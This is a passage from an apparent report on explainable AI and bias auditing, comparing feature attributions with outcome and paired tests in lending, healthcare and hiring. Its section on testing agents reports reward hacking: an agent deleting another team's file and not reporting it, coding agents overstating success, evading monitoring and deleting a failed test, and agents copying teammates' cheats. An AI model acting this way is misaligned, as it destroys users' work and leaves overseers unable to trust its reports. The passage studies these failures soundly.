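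Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets, including records of criminal defendants and of German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was greater on the loan data, which has 20 inputs compared with seven in the defendants' records, and greater still on news articles. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two other popular methods had a correlation of almost zero.

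Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures how much the score changes when an input rises by one unit, so in the points table the gradient for time in the job is +5 for every applicant. For a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP multiplies that 5 by the difference between the applicant's years and the average. If she has one year in her job and the average is six, her SHAP value is −25. Both numbers are correct, because an extra year would add 5 points to her score, and having five years fewer than average lowers it by 25. The experiments fit this explanation, since Gradients agreed strongly with a smoothed version of itself but disagreed with methods that multiply the gradient by the input's value.

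Practitioners could choose between two such explanations if they knew which question mattered, but Krishna and colleagues found that few did. They showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### Why credit doesn't predict change

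In the points table, a reader who knows the average can calculate the points per year from SHAP's −25. The applicant is five years below the average, so each year is worth 5 points. A more complex model has no fixed rate per year, so the same calculation can give a badly wrong answer.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved how serious this is for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a popular method for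 neural networks that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way inside that neighbourhood and another way outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Under these assumptions, nobody who sees only the attribution can be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the output responds to small changes in an input. Sensitivity here is the chance of detecting a behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out in a model that doesn't, each taken for the least favourable model. Their sum can't exceed 1, which a coin toss achieves.

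Suppose a model scores people on income alone, the average score is 0.60 and one applicant gets 0.40. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be −0.20, the difference between her score and the average. A model that fits these numbers could give either higher or lower scores to people who earn slightly more than she does. The attribution is −0.20 in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether earning slightly more would raise her score.

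The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model, but the methods might still work on the models that engineers actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five datasets of records and three of images, training ten networks on each. They checked whether the explanations could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the record datasets, but no method was reliable on images. The theorem doesn't cover linear models, whose behaviour all the methods recover exactly.

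They propose testing the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. For ten inputs, and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of real sensitivities without any false alarms. A lender can check a counterfactual the same way, and a loan model is small enough that this takes little compute.

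A recent experiment on a language model also found that attributions reflect the size of a feature's effect better than its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 of the model's internal features with the effects of altering those features. The scores correlated modestly with how much each feature mattered (0.25 to 0.28), but had no detectable relation to whether it pushed the result up or down.

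### When retraining changes the reasons

An explanation that is accurate about one model may still depend on chance in how that model was trained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, discuss a credit model that uses both annual income and the ratio of debt to income. The two are strongly correlated, so a model can predict repayment about equally well by relying mainly on either. If engineers retrained the model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers that start training, they could find that income was the most important input in about half the models and the debt ratio in the rest.

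Caraker and colleagues proved that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can include every pair of inputs, be faithful to each model and remain stable under retraining. If one model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio, a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%, which they consider an underestimate.

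Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models, which reduces the rate of reversals to below 1%. Equally important inputs are then tied, so the ranking is no longer complete. The average is useful to a lender that wants to know what its data and training method tend to produce. It doesn't describe the one model that refused a particular applicant, unless the lender also makes its decisions by averaging the 25 models. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP calculates each model's values correctly. An applicant's explanation might accurately name income as the main reason, even though an equally good model trained on the same data would have given her a different one.

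### Less accurate explanations for some groups

An explanation method can also be more accurate for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often the simple model inside an explanation gives the same prediction as the original model. Their four datasets covered incomes, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending.

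The largest gaps came from using LIME to explain neural networks. On the bar exam data, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. On the income data, agreement for men and women differed by 20.6 points. The gaps were much smaller on the other two datasets, and none exceeded 2.4 points when the original model was itself linear. The group with the least accurate explanations wasn't always the smallest.

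SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because its credits add up to the model's output by definition. The lack of a gap therefore doesn't show that the credits are equally informative for everyone. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer inputs, as companies often do to make them readable, SHAP had gaps too.

An explanation that is less accurate for one group than another can hide a difference in how the original model treats them. Suppose the lender's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, but a simpler model meant to explain it approves 55% and 50%. An auditor who examined only the simpler model would find a gap of 5 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the distortion always equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, which here are 5 points too low for men and 10 too high for women. If the average errors were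 the same for both groups, the gap would not change. Such distortions can arise by accident, but Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report that people can also deliberately make explanations hide a bias.

Changing how explanations are trained can narrow the gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues tried a version of LIME that gives extra weight to the cases it first gets wrong. For neural networks, it reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets but didn't eliminate them. Balancing the number of training examples from each group mostly didn't help when the explanation was a small decision tree.

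One study estimated the harm from unequally accurate explanations by simulating a law school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation for each applicant. When the explanations were less accurate for one sex, the officer's decisions were too. The simulation suggested that more than 200 of about 60,000 applicants a year could get the wrong result because of this. Its figures for how people respond to explanations came from experiments on a different task, so the size of the effect on real admissions officers is unknown.

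## Finding faults with explanations and with tests of outcomes

The second premise of the argument for explanation is that a correct account of how a system reached its outputs would show any bias or fault in the system. The main alternative is the outcome test, which checks a system's decisions without examining how it reached them. Companies have limited money for checking their models, so it matters which faults each method finds or misses.

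### A model that ignores gender

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and the lender's model approves everyone with an unbroken employment record. Seventy men and 40 women have one, and many of the other women took time out to raise children. The model never uses gender, so an interventional SHAP explanation, which credits only the inputs a model uses, gives gender a score of zero for every applicant. The parity ratio, which is the women's approval rate divided by the men's, is nonetheless 40/70, or 0.57.

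The lender then retrains the model, and the new version also approves women whose career break lasted less than two years. That adds 30 women, so the model approves 70 applicants of each sex and the ratio is 1. It still refuses ten men whose breaks were equally short. Gender is now an important input, and changing the gender on every application would reverse 40 of the 200 decisions.

An auditor who treated a low weight on gender as a sign of fairness would pass the first model, which has a wide gap in approval rates, and fail the second, which has no gap. A low weight is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal approval rates, as Deck and colleagues argue.

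A paired test would give the same result as the explanation for each model, because both methods check for direct use of gender. Only counting results by group reveals the gap. US law covers both problems. Using the first model might count as disparate impact, and using the second might count as disparate treatment.

The lender may have a better option than either model. If people with short breaks repay as reliably as people with none, it can approve both. It would then approve 80 men and 70 women, a ratio of 0.88, without using gender. To find this option, somebody has to notice that the employment rule causes the gap between men and women, and an explanation would help. The chart for each refused woman would show her employment record as the reason, and a loan officer who knew that more women take career breaks could guess that the rule was causing the gap.

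The conditional form of SHAP, which also credits inputs that only correlate with those the model uses, would give a stronger hint. In the first model, it would give gender a credit of 0.075 for every man and −0.075 for every woman. But those credits differ by 0.15, only half the real gap of 0.30, and calculating them requires a record of each applicant's gender.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a lending platform whose model excluded race and gender, as US lenders' models do to comply with the law. An explanation limited to the model's inputs therefore could not have mentioned either. Only the comparison of profits revealed that the model overestimated women's risk.

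### Picking out biased predictions

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested the premise on models that detect toxic comments online. Such models can mark a harmless comment as toxic because it mentions a particular race or religion. The experiments covered two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, which label each comment, and three small decoder models, which generate text and here answered yes or no. Wang and colleagues applied 16 variants of common explanation methods, which score each word for its influence on the model's output. They tried using these scores to pick out biased predictions, to choose the fairest of several models, and to reduce bias during training.

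For the first use, they needed an independent measure of bias, so they ran a paired test. They replaced the words for one group with words for another, such as "black" with "white", and recorded how much the model's confidence in its original verdict changed. They then checked whether the explanations gave the group words larger scores in the comments where confidence changed most. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the scores and the measured bias, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

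The table shows some of the results for race. Faithfulness here is based on how far the model's confidence falls when the researchers mask the words an explanation ranks highest, so a larger number is better.

| Explanation method | Correlation with bias, BERT | Correlation with bias, Qwen3-4B | Faithfulness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
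| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested | 16.08 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

Occlusion, the best method for revealing bias on BERT, hides one word at a time and records how the output changes. SHAP, which many companies use, did poorly on BERT, and its explanations had almost no relationship with bias on Qwen3-4B, a decoder model. A company that chose SHAP because it is popular could therefore have concluded that explanations don't reveal bias.

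The best correlation on Qwen3-4B was only 0.32, but it was enough to sort comments usefully. Wang and colleagues split 4,000 predictions into two halves by the gradient score of the group word. Swapping the group changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the half with the larger scores and 0.1 in the other. Asking Qwen3-4B whether bias had influenced its verdicts worked much worse. The answer was yes in only 86 cases, and those were less biased on average than the rest.

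More faithful explanations were not consistently better at finding bias. DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network's layers, had the highest faithfulness score on BERT but ranked behind ten other methods at detecting bias. The two versions of occlusion differ only in that one drops the plus and minus signs from its numbers. Dropping the signs removed most of the faithfulness score but slightly improved bias detection.

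Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their faithfulness test covers every word of a comment, while their bias measure covers only the words that refer to a group. The faithfulness test also masks words, while the bias measure replaces them with others. An explanation can therefore be a poor account of why a model flagged a comment and still help an auditor find biased verdicts. This makes the second premise less dependent on the first than it appears, at least when software processes the scores. The same scores could still mislead a person who took them as the model's reasons.

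Ease of reading was also a poor guide to how well an explanation revealed bias. In a small trial with 48 comments, annotators used explanations to judge how far each verdict relied on racial bias. They rated one gradient-based method the easiest to interpret, but their judgements with it had a correlation of only 0.12 with the paired test, compared with 0.43 for occlusion that ignored direction.

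### Choosing and training fairer models

A company buying a model usually wants to know which candidate is fairest. Wang and colleagues ranked seven versions of each encoder model and four versions of each decoder model by the average score their explanations gave to group words. They compared these rankings with those from running the paired test on a few hundred comments. No explanation method consistently matched the paired test, which ranked the decoder models perfectly.

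The explanations also often took more computation. Occlusion took about four seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B because it runs the model again for each word. Wang and colleagues think that techniques for removing bias also change how a model's attributions behave, so scores from two models aren't comparable. They advise against using these scores to choose between models.

Neither the explanations nor measurements on the small sample did better than chance at ranking models by how equal their accuracy or error rates were across groups. A few hundred cases can be enough for a paired test to show that swapping a word changes a model's verdict, but too few to compare error rates, which depend on the much smaller number of mistakes in each group.

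Explanations were more useful in training. Normally, training reduces a single number, the loss, which measures the model's errors. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on group words:

L = L_task + α × L_debias

Here L_task is the ordinary loss, L_debias is the average score the explanation gives to group words, and α sets the weight of L_debias. In one experiment on BERT, with scores calculated using Integrated Gradients, the gap in false negative rates between comments mentioning Black people and those mentioning White people fell from 8.9 percentage points to 2.1, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. The gap in false positive rates, already small, widened from 1.0 to 3.3 points even in the version tuned to reduce it.

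A model trained with a penalty like this could learn to produce explanations that look unbiased while it still discriminates. Wang and colleagues tested for this by repeating the detection experiment on the retrained models. Occlusion and most of the methods based on the overall size of a gradient still found biased predictions. Attention-based explanations became much less useful, particularly when the training penalty had also used attention. An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the explanation method the provider used in training.

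These experiments measured bias with a paired test, which an auditor could run directly. An explanation would have a clear advantage if it pointed to a word nobody had thought to swap, but Wang and colleagues only looked at words on a list they had prepared. The results for gender held up when they cut the list from 222 words for each gender to a few pronouns, so an auditor doesn't need a complete list. The main experiments also covered only hate speech, where the word for a group appears in the text, while in a loan file the same information may be spread across many proxies.

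### Dropping an input or searching for another model

Under US fair-lending rules, lenders look for less discriminatory alternatives, models that predict repayment about as well but produce a smaller gap between groups. Black and colleagues found that lenders have a minimum level of anti-discrimination practice that is largely absent in other fields, so lending is a good field for testing whether explanations lead to better models.

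The nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University tested tools from seven technology companies, along with SHAP, LIME and other free software, on models built for the study. The models ranged from logistic regression to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), some tools reliably identified the inputs that mattered most to a model, though no tool was best at every task.

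*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) reports on companies that tried to use this information. Each company listed the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap between groups, and four then proposed models meant to be fairer. Two of the proposals simply dropped the inputs most closely related to the gap. The resulting models were not significantly fairer and were significantly worse at predicting repayment.

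Correlated inputs are a likely reason. If the lender in the earlier example deleted employment history, the retrained model could use time in the current job instead, which career breaks also reduce. The gap would remain, and the model would have lost the more accurate of the two inputs.

Other proposals automated the search for a better model. The research team built one method that trained models to predict repayment well while keeping the groups' average scores close together. By changing how much each aim counted, the team produced models with different balances between accuracy and fairness. Another method tried many combinations of inputs and settings, without using race or gender during the search. A separate compliance team then tested the results for fairness and accuracy.

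These searches worked significantly better than dropping inputs, and the improvements carried over to new data with a different mix of applicants. The best method depended on the type of model and on the measure of fairness. All the methods rely on outcome tests, because the software or the compliance team has to measure the gap for each candidate model, but nobody has to understand why one model's gap is smaller than another's.

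The study is good evidence against deleting flagged inputs mechanically, but Blattner and colleagues give no effect sizes, so a lender can't tell how much fairness it would gain from a search or how much accuracy it would lose by dropping inputs. They also didn't test investigating a flagged input and changing how the model uses it. A team that saw employment history at the top of the list might check whether short breaks predict missed payments, and then treat them differently instead of deleting the input. In the earlier example, that change raised the parity ratio from 0.57 to 0.88.

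### Accidental cues in X-rays

The best-known safety success for explanations comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers had reported that models could detect the disease in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar models and found that they did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021).

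The training data made this likely. Images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources would help a model tell the two groups apart. Heat maps showed that the models relied partly on the edges of the image and on the letters radiographers place beside the body to mark left and right. DeGrave and colleagues also used a second network to alter images until the models' predictions changed, and these letters were among the features it altered.

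A test at another hospital had already revealed that something was wrong, and the explanations helped show what it was. DeGrave and colleagues also make the stronger argument that explanations might catch faults such a test would miss, because an accidental cue may be present at the new hospital too. If hospitals everywhere X-rayed their sickest patients lying down, for example, a model could achieve good average accuracy by detecting posture, but it would miss the disease in patients who were well enough to stand.

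However, the markers were easy to recognise because they were visible, occupied one place in the image, and obviously had nothing to do with lungs. DeGrave and colleagues also had good reason to suspect the data before they looked.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a spurious cue to somebody who didn't know what it was. The researchers added artificial cues to images, including a text tag, a stripe and a blurred background, and trained models that demonstrably relied on them. They then tried three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, methods that look for human concepts, and methods that find the most influential training examples.

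They found the explanations ineffective for this purpose, especially with blur, which has no particular location for a heat map to highlight. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't. Such false alarms make explanations much less useful in practice, because an engineer has to check every warning with a separate test.

The two results are compatible because explanations are good for confirming a suspicion about a visible cue, but much worse for helping people notice a fault they don't already suspect. Both studies are several years old and concern image models that are small by current standards. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are newer and cover text, but they fit the same pattern, since the researchers chose in advance which words to examine. This pattern seriously limits the second premise, because the faults that most need finding in a deployed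 system are the ones its provider didn't anticipate.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

Sometimes a model makes accurate predictions from sensible inputs, but its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically.

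The researchers had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. If the score measured medical need equally well for everyone, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated removing this difference by replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients, which raised the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

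The model did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The score predicted costs fairly accurately for both groups, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

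A feature explanation would probably have looked reassuring. For a Black patient with a low score, it might have listed few hospital visits and low past bills, which are good reasons to expect low future bills. To find the fault, a doctor would have had to ask whether costs were the right thing to predict, and an explanation of one patient's score doesn't prompt that question.

The researchers in this case found the cause of the problem, although people often object that outcome tests reveal only that a problem exists. They could do so because they knew what the developers had trained the model to predict and had a separate measure of patients' health. They trained new models on the same data with different targets. When they replaced total costs with the number of active chronic conditions, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. They then worked with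 the company on a version that predicted a combination of health and costs, which reduced the bias by 84%.

A tester with only the scores and the health records would have found the gap but could only have guessed at the reason. To find the reason, the tester would also have needed a simple disclosure about the system as a whole, namely what the score predicts. The test also required a record of each patient's race.

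### Matched résumés

Unlike a count of outcomes by group, a paired test can separate the effect of an applicant's name from the effect of their qualifications. Researchers have run many paired tests on language models that assess job applicants, with conflicting results.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. The versions of each résumé had the same work history, education and skills but different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases. One candidate might appear as Mrs. Emily Walker, a "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical lead". Five mostly older language models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

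Salary estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher in all ten combinations of model and role. With GPT-4o-mini in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the difference averaged $899. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

The descriptive phrases make the result harder to interpret, because a human recruiter might also pay a technical lead more than a people manager. Keita and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on 300 résumés, varying the phrases and the identity details separately. The phrases raised the estimate in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models given the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four given the role of a senior expert. Where the effect of these identity details was clear, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the total gap. A paired test can therefore help locate a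 cause, but only among the details the tester chose to vary.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, got very different results from newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, changing only the name. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points.

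A null result means little if the test could not have detected a real effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their test by adding disparities of known size to some of the rankings. They estimated an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. They may therefore have missed small biases, which can affect many people when a large employer uses the same model for every vacancy.

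In this study, candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a position in the ranking. This advantage was about twice the largest difference between demographic groups (0.094 standard deviations against 0.049), though the uncertainty is large enough that the two could be equal. A tester who usually listed White candidates first could easily mistake the advantage of coming first for racial bias.

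Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In one part of the study, changing the wording of the instructions seemed to move Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points relative to White candidates' ratings. But the groups had received different applications, and the Black names were on weaker ones. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

The models also usually identified obvious tests. When four candidates had identical applications and names that suggested four different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked in a separate session what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference, because they also ranked candidates equal whenever the only difference was something irrelevant, such as a hobby.

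The researchers had to mix candidates of varying quality to disguise the test and get informative rankings. Most of their requests also gave the models minimal instructions and turned off their reasoning, but other researchers have found bias that appears only when a hiring prompt includes realistic details.

The two studies used different models, varied different cues and asked for different judgements. A salary estimate, for instance, can change by 1%, while a rating from 1 to 5 may not change at all. So neither study refutes the other, and a company can't safely rely on either for a different model or task. It would need to test the model it intends to use, with its own instructions and in the format its staff will use.

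### Real applicants with their names removed

A name test would also miss any bias that works through the rest of the résumé. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, asked language models to score each candidate's fit, and counted how many in each group scored at or above the median.

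GPT-4o treated men and women almost identically, with a parity ratio of 0.997. Its lowest ratio for race was 0.774, because 76.6% of Asian candidates reached the cut-off but only 59.3% of Native American candidates did. Across the nine language models, the lowest race ratio ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. Swapping names could not have changed these results, because the models never saw a name.

These ratios are harder to interpret than a paired test because the counts are consistent with two explanations. The groups may have differed in how well they suited the jobs they applied for, or the models may have given people lower scores because of proxies such as a college or a neighbourhood organisation. Some of the estimates are also imprecise. The margin of error around 0.774 is 0.071, so the true ratio could be above the four-fifths threshold.

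Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring software vendor Eightfold, report a much better race ratio of 0.957 for the company's own product. The product was also more accurate at predicting which candidates had progressed, so the greater equality didn't reduce accuracy. But Eightfold chose the data, instructions and cut-off for this comparison, so a buyer would want to repeat it on their own applicants.

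### Testing what agents do

The outcome to test for a software agent is a series of actions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety and security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete an ordinary task. For each model, Gray Swan publishes the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

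*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A check that measured only free space would have recorded a success.

Cheating rates differ widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst performer Faisal mentions, cheated in 62.8%. A company choosing between these models learns more from these rates than from reading explanations of a few successful runs, and it doesn't need access to the models' internals.

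The rates are less useful for deciding what to fix. An engineer at Google would need to know whether an agent cheated because it misread the instructions, found the task impossible or had learned in training that shortcuts get rewarded. Each cause would need a different remedy. Records of failed runs can help because they show the step at which the agent went wrong, even if they don't establish why.

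Test scenarios may also differ from real work. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging how realistic the scenarios are. Agents may behave better in safety tests than in use if they recognise those tests as readily as language models recognise name tests.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 8,600 real sessions in which people used agents to write software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in a similar share it evaded monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. This kind of fault therefore occurs outside the laboratory, though the 2% isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's rates because the tasks, models and definitions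 of misbehaviour differ.

Companies increasingly run several agents together, and a model that behaves well alone may misbehave in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate had cheated and had its work accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

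The habit also carried over to a different problem with no earlier submissions to copy. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. A low rate of cheating in tests of single agents is therefore weak evidence about how a team will behave, and a company that plans to deploy a team should test the whole team on the kind of work it will do.

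## Whether people decide better when they see explanations

The third premise is that someone who sees an explanation recognises the system's bias or fault and makes a better decision. Researchers test this by comparing the decisions of people who see an AI's recommendations with explanations to those of people who see the recommendations alone. Most of these experiments measure only accuracy. In a few, researchers use a model they deliberately made unfair or unreliable, which tests more directly whether explanations help people catch faults.

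### The average gain in accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. People who saw an AI's predictions and explanations made more accurate decisions than people who had no help, by 0.52 standard deviations across 4,589 participants. This gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves. People who saw both predictions and explanations were only 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people who saw predictions alone, across 7,706 participants.

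A standard deviation measures how widely participants' scores vary. If it were 10 percentage points, AI help with explanations would raise accuracy by about 5 points over no help, but by only about 1 point over AI help without explanations.

Even that may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in assigning participants, excluding them or reporting results distorted the outcome. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in the high-risk experiments and 0.11 in those with some concerns. In the low-risk experiments it was 0.05, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.14, so a large average benefit looks unlikely in the best experiments. When Haag removed the high-risk experiments, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

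The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. Results varied between experiments, so a small average doesn't rule out a useful effect in a particular task.

### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

An average gain in accuracy doesn't show that people have become better at noticing faults. Suppose a lender's model is right about 80 of every 100 applicants, and a loan officer follows 80% of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. The officer follows 64 correct recommendations and rejects 4 wrong ones, which makes 68 good decisions.

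The lender then adds explanations that make every recommendation more persuasive, and the officer follows 90% of the recommendations. The officer follows 72 correct recommendations and rejects 2 wrong ones, for a total of 74 good decisions. Accuracy rises by 6 points, but the officer catches half as many of the model's errors as before.

Over-reliance, which means following an AI recommendation when it is wrong, rises from 16 cases to 18 in this example. If a model is more accurate than its users, almost anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their average accuracy. A lender that measured only accuracy would therefore count these explanations as a success, even though they made its staff worse at catching the model's mistakes.

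### A loan model biased against women

The loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows how this can happen with bias. They took about 14,000 real loans from the website Prosper and assigned each borrower an invented gender, so that women had repaid late more often than men. They then trained one model that used gender and another that used the borrower's college, which was a proxy for gender because some of the colleges were women's colleges.

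The researchers recruited 350 participants online in the United States, and each judged ten applicants with the help of one model's predictions. In every set, the model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time, so its own parity ratio was 0.67. Some participants also saw a feature-attribution chart for each applicant. The researchers didn't mention fairness until participants had finished the first ten applicants.

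When the model used gender, participants who saw the charts were much more likely to call it unfair. But they made less fair decisions than participants who saw no charts, with a parity ratio 0.13 lower. The charts reduced their approval rate for women by 13 percentage points and did not significantly change the rate for men.

When the model used the applicant's college, the charts didn't help participants notice the bias at all, and the parity ratio was 0.10 lower. Participants who saw charts began to judge the colleges in line with the model's predictions. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college". Participants without charts also judged the colleges, but by their own ideas of prestige.

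The charts raised accuracy by about 4 points for the model that used gender and 2 points for the one that used college. However, the researchers had to estimate who would have repaid, and their estimate included the link they had created between being a woman and paying late, so a participant who adopted the model's bias could score as more accurate.

In every condition, people's decisions were still fairer on average than the model's recommendations, so the explanations weakened a useful human check without removing it. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment on rental housing bids by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in which explanations made people's decisions less fair and the effect persisted after the researchers removed the AI.

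In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) found that the effect of explanations on people's decisions depends on which features the explanations highlight. Participants read short biographies and guessed each person's occupation with help from an AI, which highlighted the words that had influenced its prediction. When it highlighted words that revealed gender, people considered it less fair and overrode more of the predictions that fitted gender stereotypes. They accepted more of its mistakes that fitted those stereotypes when it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job.

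The highlighting did not help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones in either case. It changed how often they followed the AI, which made their decisions fairer or less fair depending on which words were highlighted. In the occupation study, people who saw that a model used gender resisted its stereotyped predictions, whereas in the loan study by Goyal and colleagues, people noticed the problem but still approved fewer women. Both experiments suggest that bias is hardest for people to correct when it is hidden in information that looks relevant, as it usually is in lending.

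### Telling people about the bias

Before showing participants the second set of ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told them that the model had approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and that this failed the four-fifths rule. Some participants in the college version also saw how strongly each college was associated with men or women. The others got only a general warning that a model can discriminate through proxies, for example by using zip code as a proxy for race.

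The table shows how the parity ratio changed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Comparison | Model used gender | Model used college |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Disclosing the bias and the colleges' link to gender, without explanations | not tested | +0.06 |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* |
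| Disclosing the bias and the colleges' link to gender, with explanations | not tested | +0.16* |
| Explanations and the fullest disclosure, compared with neither | +0.01 | +0.03 |

Disclosure worked best for participants who could also see the charts. Without a chart, people who knew about the bias and the colleges were more likely to call the model unfair, but they couldn't see how much the college had influenced each prediction. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and wasn't sure what to do about it. With a chart, participants could see when an applicant's college had counted heavily against them and could discount its effect.

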